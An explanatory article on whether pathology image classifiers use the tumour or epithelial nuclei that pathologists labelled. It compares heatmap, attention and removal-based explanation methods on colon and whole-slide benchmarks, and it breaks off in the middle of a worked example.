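# Whether pathology image classifiers rely on the nuclei that pathologists labelled

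## Image patches, labelled nuclei and what an explanation shows

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Scanners now turn these slices into digital images, and researchers train neural networks on the images to do some of the same work. In the simplest task, the network receives a patch, a small square cut from the scan, and returns a label such as "tumour" or "normal". Researchers can check the label against the pathologist's answer, but it is harder to find out which part of the patch led to it. To do so, they usually compute an explanation of the network's output and compare it with cells that a pathologist has marked.

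A classifier can correctly label a patch of breast tissue "tumour" by relying on different features. It may use the nuclei of the cancer cells, as a pathologist would hope. But immune cells called lymphocytes often gather in and around tumours, and Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, warn that a network may learn to associate lymphocytes with the tumour label instead of detecting cancer cells. The classifier may also use the darkness of the stain, if the laboratory that supplied the cancer slides stained them a little darker than the laboratory that supplied the normal ones. A feature like this, which is associated with the label in the data but isn't what the label means, is called a confounder.

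Hägele and colleagues built an extreme case by adding a single-coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every cancer patch. The square was close in colour to the stain and covered about 0.06% of the 200 by 200 pixel patch, and in some images it was hardly visible. The network they trained on the altered dataset reached 100% test accuracy, and its heatmaps showed that it had relied on the square and not on the cells.

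That network dates from 2020, but newer ones have the same weakness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, tested current pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on unlabelled slides. In the training data for a lymph-node tumour classifier, all 3,200 normal patches came from one Dutch hospital and all 3,200 tumour patches from another. In the test data, the pairing was reversed. The AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one, fell to nearly zero because the classifiers were sorting patches by hospital. Guessing would give 0.5. Adjusting the stain colours to a common standard helped but did not fully solve the problem.

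### Stained tissue and the nuclei in it

A slice of tissue a few microns thick is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it first. The standard dyes are haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the cytoplasm around the nucleus and the matrix between cells pink. The shades vary considerably. The review *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* describes one set of slides that looked pinkish when scanned on one machine and more purple on another. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026), which covers 13 staining protocols and seven scanners, the staining protocol mainly affected the intensity of the haematoxylin, while the scanner had more influence on the eosin.

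Scanning a glass slide produces a full digital copy called a whole-slide image. This image can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, with each pixel commonly covering 0.25 to 1 micron of tissue (Gupta, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2022, *AI and Pathology*). Researchers cut it into patches, often 224 or 512 pixels on a side. An image of that size yields about 200,000 patches of 224 pixels, including blank glass. At 0.5 microns per pixel, each of these patches is 112 microns wide. In *Towards comprehensive cellular characterisation of H&E slides* (Adjadj, Bannier and colleagues, 2025), pathologists annotated 69,108 nuclei in 530 regions of exactly that width, or about 130 per region, so a single label for a patch this size covers roughly a hundred nuclei.

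Those objects are of several kinds. PanNuke, a public collection of 189,744 labelled nuclei from 19 tissues, which Gamper, Koohbanani and colleagues (2020), in *PanNuke Dataset Extension, Insights and Baselines*, describe, has five types:

- neoplastic, for all tumour cells, benign tumours included;
- epithelial, for non-tumour cells of linings and glands;
- inflammatory, for immune cells such as lymphocytes and macrophages;
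- connective, for soft-tissue cells such as fibroblasts;
- dead.

A nucleus labelled "neoplastic" is not necessarily malignant. A dataset with only a broad "epithelial" class may group healthy and cancerous cells together, since carcinomas arise from epithelium. The newer dataset of Adjadj and colleagues has 13 cell types and separates, for instance, neutrophils from eosinophils.

Cancer changes how nuclei look. Gupta and colleagues describe lymphocyte nuclei as dark, round and about 8 microns across, and cancer cell nuclei as irregular and generally larger than 10 microns. The review *Nuclear Envelope Integrity in Health and Disease* reports that in pancreatic cancer the nucleus also takes up more of the cell, and its nucleoli, the dense bodies inside it, are enlarged. Pathologists also look for dividing cells, coarse chromatin and pleomorphism, which *Nuclear morphologies* defines as increased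 variation in nuclear size and shape.

Some diagnoses, however, depend on more than nuclei. Gamper and colleagues explain that carcinoma in situ and invasive carcinoma both consist of malignant cells but differ in whether a surrounding layer still encloses them. They also report that pathologists who label nuclei frequently zoom out to see the neighbouring structures. A classifier that uses tissue around the tumour nuclei may therefore be doing something a pathologist would endorse.

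Colour is a further complication because it partly reflects biology. Malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so take up more haematoxylin, which makes a cancerous patch bluer or darker on average. Using only colour statistics, with no information about shape or position, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Beyond Morphology*, separated benign from malignant breast tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 89% at 100× magnification. That was the best of twelve combinations of colour feature and classifier; the other eleven scored between 67% and 82%. At 200× the best combination scored 39%, below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the test split was unusual. The 89% probably overstates how well colour separates the classes. Even so, a classifier can get a good share of the signal in some of these datasets from colour alone,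 without identifying any cells.

### What a pathologist's mark makes testable

The easiest annotation to get is the slide label, "benign" or "malignant", which pathologists already produce during routine care. Researchers can use it only to test whether a prediction is correct. A label on each patch narrows the location to about a hundred microns but does not show what inside the patch matters.

If a tumour region is outlined, an experimenter can measure how much of an explanation falls inside the outline. But a tumour region also contains lymphocytes, blood vessels and connective tissue, so a classifier that responds only to lymphocytes inside the tumour could pass this test.

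Telling those apart requires annotations of single cells. A point on each cell, with its type, is enough to compare the relevance of cancer cells with that of lymphocytes, but the experimenter must decide how large a disc around the point counts as the cell. An outline of each nucleus removes that choice. It also lets the experimenter measure a nucleus's size and shape, or erase that nucleus from the image without changing its neighbours.

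Few of these outlines were drawn by hand. For PanNuke, a network proposed nuclei and their types, pathologists verified and corrected them over seven rounds, and a program called NuClick then generated an outline from each verified point. Adjadj and colleagues used the same program on points that pathologists had placed. For their validation regions, two or three pathologists worked independently, and only nuclei that at least two had marked were kept. The pathologists disagreed about the types of nuclei and about which nuclei to mark, so an unlabelled spot may still contain a tumour nucleus.

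### How explanation methods assign relevance

An explanation method scores parts of the input by how much they contributed to the output. The score of a pixel, nucleus or patch is called its relevance.

Gradient methods compute how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes; the result is a saliency map. Class-activation maps work deeper inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, its feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern, and Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this kind, weights the grids by their influence on the score. Let $F^k_{p,q}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(p,q)$, $y$ the raw score of the class, and $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the grid. In the notation of Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness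 Gains*, slightly simplified, the weight of a feature map is its average gradient, and the heatmap $g$ is the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{p,q}}, \qquad g_{p,q} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_{p,q}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class by taking the maximum with zero. Its grid is also coarse. In ResNet-50, the standard network that Akter and colleagues used, the last feature maps have one position for every 32 by 32 pixels. At 0.5 microns per pixel, each position is 16 microns across, twice the width of a lymphocyte's nucleus, so Grad-CAM can pick out a neighbourhood but hardly a single nucleus.

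Relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share. The shares can be positive or negative, and they form a much finer map than a Grad-CAM grid.

Removal methods hide or alter part of the image and record how the network's output changes. Occlusion moves one mask across the image, RISE averages over thousands of random masks, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. These methods don't require access to the network's interior, but they do require running it many times.

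Only networks built with an attention mechanism have attention weights. When one label covers a whole bag of patches, such a network predicts from a weighted average of the patches, and a patch's attention weight is its learned share of that average.

Concept scores are assigned to a concept, such as necrosis (dead tissue), rather than to a location in the image. To compute one with TCAV, a researcher collects patches that show the concept and finds the direction in one of the network's internal layers that separates them from random patches. The researcher then measures whether the class score rises along that direction.

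### Agreement with the labels and reliance on the cells

Anyone comparing a heatmap with a pathologist's labels needs to distinguish the explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what experts consider important. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes to measure it by overlap with human labels, for example by dividing the area that the heatmap and label share by the total area they cover. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. The distinction predates its use in pathology. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, argues that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

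For tumour nuclei the possibilities are these.

| | The model uses the labelled cells | The model does not use the labelled cells |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation agrees with the labels** | Relevance lies on the tumour nuclei, and the prediction depends on them. | Relevance lies on the tumour nuclei, but the prediction depends on something else, such as one hospital's stain. |
| **The explanation does not agree** | The prediction depends on the tumour nuclei, but the method puts the relevance elsewhere. | Relevance lies away from the tumour nuclei, and so does whatever decided the prediction, as with the painted square. |

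Comparing a heatmap with pathologists' labels shows how much the two overlap, but not whether the model relies on the labelled nuclei. Overlap can be high even if the model doesn't use the tumour nuclei, because the explanation may highlight them anyway. Low overlap may mean either that the model relies on the wrong features or that the explanation method highlights the wrong areas.

The top right case can easily arise. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the way a scan is built or prepared, or the network's built-in biases, can place a heatmap over a lesion that played no part in the prediction. In an H&E image the nuclei are dark objects with sharp borders, so a method that tends to trace edges would mark nuclei as relevant almost regardless of how the network uses them.

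Agreement with the labels is stronger evidence that a model uses tumour nuclei if it is rarer among models that do not. Suppose a method agreed with the labels for 90% of models that use tumour nuclei and 60% of models that do not. Seeing agreement should then raise someone's confidence that a model uses them from 50% to only 60%. If the second figure were 5%, their confidence should rise to about 95%. Neither rate can be calculated from the overlap score alone.

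Akter and colleagues show, on brain MRI rather than tissue slides, that heatmaps can overlap a tumour better without a matching gain in faithfulness. They compared an ordinary classifier of three tumour types with one trained to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image is flipped or cropped. With this training, the share of heatmaps whose brightest pixel fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of total relevance inside it rose from 11% to 18%. Three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The more consistent model did slightly better when the experimenters restored pixels in order of relevance (0.78 against 0.73) and slightly worse when they deleted pixels in that order (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). When they removed whole regions, the two models tied at 0.57. The result is modest because it comes from one dataset and one random seed, but it is enough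 to refute the assumption that better overlap brings better faithfulness.

In the same experiment, both classifiers recognised pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but fewer than 13% of the heatmaps peaked inside the tumour. This result belongs in the bottom row, and Akter and colleagues are right not to assign it to a column. Earlier work had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, so the classifiers could plausibly have used a shortcut. The numbers would also look the same if Grad-CAM had failed to locate the regions the classifiers used.

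Pathology now has its own vocabulary for the two axes of the table. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, August 2026), a set of recommendations that draws on more than 100 studies, defines seven terms. Interpretability concerns what a pathologist can read directly from a model or its normal output, and explainability concerns the evidence supplied alongside that output. Transparency, justifiability and contestability concern how a system in use is documented, defended and challenged. The two most relevant here are causability and causal validity. Causability means that the explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding. The paper lists comparison with expert-marked regions as one way to assess it, so a heatmap laid over nucleus labels is evidence of causability. Causal validity means that the highlighted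 feature influences the prediction, and showing this requires altering that feature in the image to see whether the output changes.

They criticise saliency maps in the narrow sense as noisy, unstable, sensitive to stain and scanner colour, and prone to emphasise edges over tissue structure, and consider them generally insufficient on their own for quality assurance or clinical reporting. They write that heatmaps in general "cannot distinguish between spurious correlations and causal reasoning". They still recommend checking localisation maps against expert-marked regions, which is reasonable as long as agreement isn't taken as proof that the classifier relies on those regions. They also ask researchers to report at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and to describe where the two disagree.

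Interventions can also give misleading results. If an experimenter covers a tumour nucleus with a black square and the tumour score drops, the network may be reacting to the loss of the nucleus or to the square itself, which no tissue contains. Innani and colleagues therefore advise blurring the region or filling it in from neighbouring tissue.

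## Finding epithelial nuclei in colon images from image labels alone

Nucleus labels test a classifier most fairly when it was not trained on them. With a public dataset of colon cancer tissue, researchers can reduce thousands of nucleus labels to one label per image, train a classifier on the image labels alone, and then use the nucleus labels to check which parts of the image it uses.

The University of Warwick released the dataset of 100 H&E images, each 500 by 500 pixels. *Positive-unlabeled learning for binary and multi-class cell detection in histopathology images* (2023) gives the resolution as 0.55 microns per pixel, so each image is 275 microns wide. It reports that experts marked the centres of 29,756 nuclei. Only 22,444 of these have a type: epithelial, inflammatory, fibroblast or miscellaneous. *HoVer-Net* (2018), which presents a network for outlining and classifying nuclei,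 also notes that the type labels are not exhaustive.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling turned the dataset into a yes-or-no task in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). The 50 positive images each contain at least one epithelial nucleus, and the 50 negative images contain none. The images come from both normal and malignant regions, so a model can solve this task without learning to detect cancer.

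### Attention pooling

In multiple instance learning, a training example is a bag of patches with a single label. If $y_k$ is 1 when patch $k$ contains an epithelial nucleus and 0 when it does not, the label of a bag of $K$ patches is

$$Y = \max_{k=1,\dots,K} y_k$$

The patches with $y_k = 1$ are the key instances, because they make the label true. Training uses $Y$ and never the individual $y_k$.

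Ilse and colleagues cut a patch of 27 by 27 pixels, about 15 microns across, around every marked nucleus. The model therefore does get some help from the pathologists, who have told it where the nuclei are, though not their types. A small convolutional network converts each patch into a list of 512 numbers, its embedding $h_k$. The model then averages the embeddings with learned weights:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

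The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ are learned together with the rest of the network. They give each patch a score, and the exponentials turn these scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. A final layer converts the average $z$ into the probability that the image is positive.

That final layer is linear up to its last step, which squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Each patch therefore adds its attention weight times its own evidence, meaning the number the final layer would compute from that patch's embedding alone. Take three patches, with made-up values and no constant term:

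| Patch | Raw attention score | Attention weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epithelial | 2 | 0.67 | +5 | +3.33 |
| Inflammatory | 1 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.24 |
| Fibroblast | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |

The contributions add up to 2.99, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. A heatmap of the attention weights would correctly be brightest on the epithelial patch.

Swapping the raw attention scores of the first two patches without changing the evidence gives the inflammatory patch a weight of 0.67 and the epithelial patch 0.24. The sum falls to 0.47 and the probability to 0.62. The model still classifies the image as positive because of the epithelial patch, the only one with evidence in favour, but the heatmap now peaks on the inflammatory patch, which counts against the prediction. Attention weights are never negative and do not include the evidence, so a heatmap of them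 cannot show whether the patch at its peak supports the prediction or counts against it.

On the colon images, the model reached an accuracy of 0.904 and an AUC of 0.968, averaged over five repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. The best of the simpler alternatives, an unweighted mean of the embeddings, reached 0.860 and 0.940. Taking the highest patch score as the image's score gave 0.842 and 0.914. These figures may be somewhat too high. According to *Not seeing the trees for the forest*, which uses the same task, the 100 images come from ten slides of nine patients. With ten folds and only nine patients, at least one patient's images must have been in both the training and the test data, and training on a patient's slide can make that patient's other images easier to classify.

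The evidence that attention found the epithelial nuclei is much weaker than the evidence that the model classified images accurately. Ilse and colleagues show a few images with each patch multiplied by its attention weight, beside the same images with only the epithelial patches visible. They report "a substantial matching" between the two but did not measure it. They also rescaled the weights in each image so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. After this rescaling, weights that ranged only from 0.0040 to 0.0045 would produce a heatmap with full contrast, and even an image with no epithelium would have a patch at full brightness.

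*DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports this effect on lymph node slides. With the same rescaling, attention heatmaps of tumour-free slides always had strong false positive regions. Most of those regions disappeared when the researchers used the same trained model to derive a tumour probability for each patch.

### Testing patches alone and removing them one by one

Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the example pictures with a score and did not use the marked positions of the nuclei. They divided each image into a fixed grid of 324 patches, each 27 by 27 pixels, and discarded those that were mostly blank, leaving an average of 264 per image. They excluded one image because it had no tissue patches left.

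The grid makes the task harder because many patches contain no marked nucleus, and Early and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy to this. They trained four types of model ten times each and tested them on a fifth of the images, or about 20:

- an embedding model, which keeps the largest value of each feature across the patches and classifies the result (accuracy 0.795);
- an instance model, which scores every patch separately and uses the highest score (0.795);
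- an attention model like that of Ilse and colleagues (0.830);
- a graph model, which connects every patch to every other and exchanges information between them before pooling (0.770).

For each model they compared its built-in explanation, where it has one, with methods that need only the model's outputs. All of these methods exploit the fact that a multiple instance model accepts bags of any size. Let $F_c(X)$ be the model's output for class $c$ on the bag $X$. The relevance $\phi_i$ of patch $x_i$ is then

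$$\text{Single:}\quad \phi_i = F_c(\{x_i\})$$

$$\text{One Removed:}\quad \phi_i = F_c(X) - F_c(X \setminus \{x_i\})$$

Combined is the mean of the two.

In an attention model, a patch that is alone in its bag has an attention weight of exactly 1, so Single ranks patches by their evidence. In the three-patch example, it gives 0.99 to the epithelial patch and 0.27 to each of the others, both before and after the swap. This helps when attention is highest on the wrong patch, but it can also mislead. A patch with strong evidence and an attention weight near zero hardly affects the real prediction, yet Single would still rank it first.

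One Removed measures each patch alongside the others in its bag, but its relevance scores can mislead when several patches support the same answer. Suppose an instance model scores three patches 0.95, 0.10 and 0.08, and only the first is epithelial. The output for the bag is 0.95. Without the first patch it would be 0.10, so One Removed gives that patch a relevance of 0.85 and the other two 0. If the second patch is also epithelial and scores 0.93, removing the first lowers the output only to 0.93, so the first patch's relevance falls to 0.02. Removing the second doesn't change the output, so its relevance is 0, the same as that of the patch without epithelium. Combined ranks both epithelial patches above the third, with relevances of 0.485, 0.465 and 0.04.

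Key instances are highly redundant in the colon images. Early and colleagues report that they make up 27.47% of a bag, or about 73 of 264 patches.

Redundancy also affects LIME and the closely related SHAP, which here fit simple models to random subsets of the bag. If a subset keeps each patch with probability one half, the chance that it omits all 73 key patches is about one in $10^{22}$. Almost every subset of a positive image is therefore also positive, so the subsets provide little information about which patches matter.

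The paper's own method, MILLI, also fits a linear model to the outputs on subsets, but it first ranks the patches with Single and uses the ranking to decide which subsets to draw and how heavily to weight them. Two settings control subset size, and the best settings for the colon images gave subsets of two patches on average. Since 27.47% of patches are key, about half of such pairs contain no key patch, so the outputs do vary. MILLI needs far more computation than Single (1,000 subsets per image here) because it is designed to capture interactions between patches. On artificial bags of handwritten digits, where the label depends on which digits occur together, it scored 0.942 and the next best method 0.833. The colon task has no such interactions, because one epithelial nucleus is enough to make an image positive, whatever surrounds it.

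### Scoring a ranking against the nucleus labels

The methods produce numbers on different scales, so Early and colleagues compared only the order in which each method ranks the patches. Their measure is the normalised discounted cumulative gain at $n$, or NDCG@n:

$$\text{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \,/ \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 \,/ \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the patch in position $i$ supports the class, −1 if it counts against the class and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of key instances. The logarithm gives earlier positions more weight. With $n = 3$, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If one of the top three patches is neutral and the other two support the class, the score is 0.77 when the neutral patch comes third and 0.53 when it comes first. The score excludes patches without a nucleus label.

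The results on the colon images, with standard errors of 0.02 or less, were these:

| Explanation | Attention model | Embedding model | Instance model | Graph model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 0.692 | none | 0.845 | 0.684 | 0.740 |
| Single | 0.847 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| One Removed | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.724 |
| Combined | 0.846 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
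| SHAP, random subsets | 0.717 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| SHAP, very small and very large subsets | 0.846 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.804 | 0.827 |
| LIME, random subsets | 0.716 | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.731 |
| LIME, large subsets | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.699 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| MILLI | 0.810 | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.786 |

For the attention model, the attention weights scored 0.692 and Single scored 0.847. Both scores come from the same trained models and nucleus labels, so the difference is due entirely to the explanation method. Someone who had computed only the attention heatmap might have concluded that the model makes poor use of epithelial nuclei. The graph model is an exception to the general pattern, because One Removed and both versions of LIME did better on it than Single. Early and colleagues could not explain why LIME did so well there.

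### What a random ranking would score

A score of 0.692 means little without the chance baseline. Suppose for simplicity that patches either support the class or are neutral, and that a share $p$ of the scored patches supports it. In a random order, every position holds a supporting patch with probability $p$, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NDCG@}n] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p \,/ \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 \,/ \log_2(i+1)} = p$$

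If a further share $q$ of the patches counts against the class with a relevance of −1, the expected score is $p - q$.

Key instances make up 27.47% of all the patches in a bag. The score counts only labelled patches, and key instances must make up a larger share of those. Even so, 0.692 might look well above chance.

But Early and colleagues averaged the scores over both classes, and this raises the baseline. In a positive image, a random order scores $p$ for the positive class. For the negative class the supporting patches are those with fibroblast and inflammatory nuclei, so the order scores about $1-p$. In a negative image every labelled patch supports the negative class, and any order at all scores 1. The positive class has no supporting patches there, which leaves nothing to compute. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, the average is

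$$\frac{p + (1-p) + 1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

whatever $p$ is. This is a reconstruction from the description of the scoring, and it would be lower if opposing patches counted as −1 instead of 0. The results fit it well, though. When One Removed is applied to the instance model, almost all patches tie at zero, for the reason given above, so their order is close to arbitrary. Its score was 0.682.

On this estimate, the attention weights score only 0.03 above chance, while Single scores 0.18 above chance, which is a little more than half of the way from chance to a perfect score.

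The attention weights may nevertheless have found the epithelial nuclei. Attention gives one ranking per image, and the evaluation used that ranking for both classes. In a positive image with five epithelial patches and five others, ranking all the epithelial patches first scores 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. Ranking them last scores 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, as it is for any other order. With three epithelial patches among ten, a perfect order averages only 0.71, while a method that ranks the patches separately for each class could reach 1. The graph model's built-in explanation also has one ranking for both classes, and its score of 0.684 is again close to two thirds.

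Early and colleagues distinguish which patches matter from which class each patch supports, and their score combines the two. Attention weights can show only which patches matter, so the 0.692 reflects this limitation and is weak evidence of whether the weights were high on epithelial patches. Scoring only the positive class, on positive images alone, would show whether they were.

The 0.847 for Single is more informative. It shows that the model, given one patch at a time, tends to rate patches with epithelial nuclei as more positive than patches with other nuclei, even though it was trained without patch labels. It doesn't show that the model relies on the nucleus itself, because a patch 15 microns across also contains cytoplasm and perhaps part of a neighbouring cell, and a model could recognise epithelium from their colour or texture.

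Early and colleagues also did not test on the colon images whether removing the top-ranked patches changes the prediction, because they judged the computation infeasible for bags of this size. They ran the test on the digit bags, where attention scored 0.002 and Single scored 0.164, compared with 0 for a random order. Averaging over classes puts attention at a disadvantage here too. The class probabilities add up to 1, so when patches are removed in a single fixed order, any fall in one class's probability is matched by a rise in the others, and the average change is zero.

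### Attention heatmaps in the 2026 benchmark

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, carried out the removal test on whole-slide images and with current models. They kept the cost down by removing patches in 100 groups, each with 1% of the slide's patches, instead of one at a time. They first remove the groups from most to least relevant and record the model's output after each step, then start again with the full slide and go from least to most relevant. If $X_m$ is what remains of the slide after $m$ groups, the area under each curve and the final score, called symmetric relevance gain (SRG), are

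$$\text{AUPC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m), \qquad \text{SRG} = \text{AUPC}_{\text{least first}} - \text{AUPC}_{\text{most first}}$$

Suppose a heatmap ranks the decisive fifth of a slide's patches first. Removing the most relevant patches first might lower the output from 0.9 to 0.1 after 20 steps, while removing the least relevant first would leave it at 0.9 for 80 steps. The areas under the two curves would be about 0.26 and 0.74, giving an SRG of 0.48. A random order has an expected SRG of zero.

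The test measures faithfulness without needing a pathologist's labels. It also avoids the problem of covering a nucleus with a black square, because the model accepts bags of varying size and removed patches don't have to be replaced. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that the reduced bags are therefore not unnatural inputs. Their argument is convincing for the early steps but less so for the last ones, when the model must classify a slide from a few per cent of its patches.

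The comparison covered six explanation methods. Three were attention weights, a method called Single, and layer-wise relevance propagation. The other three use gradients: the squared gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. Each model combined a pathology foundation model, UNI2 or Virchow2, with an attention, transformer or Mamba network that pools the patches. Mamba is a newer design that processes the patches as a sequence. Across ten tasks, these six combinations gave 60 settings.

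| Type of task | Task | Performance across models |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Metastasis in lymph nodes (the CAMELYON16 dataset) | AUC 0.97–1.00 |
| | Two types of lung cancer | AUC 0.86–0.98 |
| | Human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer | AUC 0.88–0.92 |
| | Mutation of the gene TP53 in lung cancer | AUC 0.62–0.71 |
| Regression | Activity of the gene AURKA in breast cancer | Rank correlation 0.65–0.69 |
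| | A DNA-repair deficiency score in breast cancer | Rank correlation 0.60–0.63 |
| Survival | Breast cancer | C-index 0.58–0.65 |
| | Glioma | C-index 0.74–0.76 |
| | Kidney cancer | C-index 0.68–0.71 |
| | Colorectal cancer | C-index 0.58–0.64 |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of these models are weak, but a heatmap can still accurately show what a weak model relies on.

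For every slide, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked the six methods and a random heatmap by SRG, from 1 for the best to 7. Averaged over all settings, Single had a mean rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. The other three methods, including attention, did much worse, with mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention fell into the same group as the random heatmap in the overall comparison. The choice of foundation model made little difference, but the pooling network mattered a good deal. Single was best for attention and Mamba networks, and relevance propagation was best for transformers. The same team had adapted relevance propagation to multiple instance learning in *xMIL* (2024), and to their credit they reported that a much simpler method did slightly better.

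Attention did better in classification than in regression or survival prediction. In one of the CAMELYON16 settings with an attention network, it was not significantly less faithful than integrated gradients, although Single and relevance propagation did better. Finding metastases, the CAMELYON16 task, is the closest in the benchmark to the colon task, since a few patches of one tissue type make the slide positive. The attention heatmaps of Ilse and colleagues may therefore have been better than one would expect from the benchmark's overall ranking.

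*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* also questions whether attention explains a model's predictions, but tries to fix this with a training objective that measures how much attention contributes to the slide's prediction and increases that contribution.

In a classification task, Single's scores are probabilities, so they can show that a patch supports a class but not that it counts against one. Single's mean rank does not reflect this weakness. In an example in *xMIL*, neither attention nor Single explained a negative prediction or picked out the relevant areas. Relevance propagation can also show evidence against a class, so it is more useful for finding out why a model missed a tumour.

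### Checking the better heatmaps against tissue measurements

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also ran a similar experiment to the colon one, with a laboratory measurement in place of nucleus labels. They used four breast cancer slides with data on the activity of two genes, FASN and ERBB2. The data came from spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points of a tissue section. They divided the slides into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches and trained a transformer network to predict each region's total activity. They withheld the values for single patches from the model, as they had withheld the nucleus types in the colon task.

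The network's predictions for whole regions correlated with the measurements at 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. For FASN, the correlations between each patch's relevance and its measured activity were between 0.54 and 0.78 on three of the four slides with relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Single. For ERBB2, they were between 0.37 and 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on the third and about 0.15 on the last. Attention correlated less well for both genes. Four patients are too few to show how often such heatmaps succeed, but the ordering of the methods agrees with the removal test, which used no measurements of the tissue.

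In a last experiment, they used nucleus types to describe what a model relies on. They took the transformer network that predicts HPV infection in head and neck cancer, selected the 10% of patches with the highest relevance on each infected slide, and used a program to classify every cell in them. On average, 51% of the cells were neoplastic cells inside the tumour and 18% were inflammatory cells inside it. These shares are hard to interpret without the same shares for the whole slide, since patches chosen at random from a tumour would also contain many neoplastic cells.

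The differences between slides are more revealing. In one group of slides, inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells in the most relevant patches, which is consistent with a known sign of HPV, dense infiltration by lymphocytes. In a second group, 74% of the cells in these patches were neoplastic, and a pathologist found none of the typical signs of infection in five of the slides. In a third group, the relevant patches contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often arise there, so the model may have recognised the organ rather than the infection.

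## How missing nucleus labels change the result of a check

In the colon images, about a quarter of the marked nuclei have no type label, and some nuclei are not marked at all, since Ilse and colleagues describe only "the majority" as marked. An unlabelled place may hold an epithelial nucleus, another kind of nucleus or none. Anyone who compares a heatmap with the labels has to decide how to count such places, and that decision can change the score from 0 to 1.

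### What the two colon papers leave out

The heatmaps of Ilse and colleagues, including three more in the appendix, show only the patches centred on nuclei and leave the rest of the image blank. These patches are described as "all patches containing cells" in the appendix, but as "marked nuclei" in the captions, which is more accurate. The model never received the unmarked nuclei or the tissue between nuclei, so it could not attend to them. This restriction explains part of the match between the heatmaps and the epithelial patches. Ilse and colleagues also do not say whether the marked nuclei include those without a type label. If these are included, an epithelial nucleus without a label would be missing from the picture of correct patches, and attention on it would look like a mistake.

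Early and colleagues divided the images into a grid of patches, partly because patches centred on nuclei would require someone to mark the nuclei in every new image. Their models therefore received all the tissue. But the score excludes unlabelled patches, so a model could rank fifty of them first without lowering its score.

The pictures in Early and colleagues' appendix, unlike the score, take all patches into account. They highlight the top $n$ patches in each image, where $n is the number of patches known to support the class. In one positive image, their method MILLI picked out some patches labelled epithelial and others without that label. Early and colleagues say the others may contain unlabelled epithelial nuclei and recommend looking at them more closely. Any of these patches with no label at all appear in the picture but do not count in the score.

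This ambiguity mainly affects the positive images, because a negative image should contain no epithelial nuclei, even in its unlabelled patches. The negative label comes from the nucleus labels, but it is fairly reliable. If experts skipped each epithelial nucleus independently with a probability of one quarter, they would miss all ten nuclei in an image about one time in a million. The image label would be wrong more often only if they skipped whole regions.

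### One ranking with two scores

Suppose a model ranks ten patches from a positive image by how strongly each supports the epithelial class. The top four have no label, the next three are labelled epithelial, and the last three have other labels.

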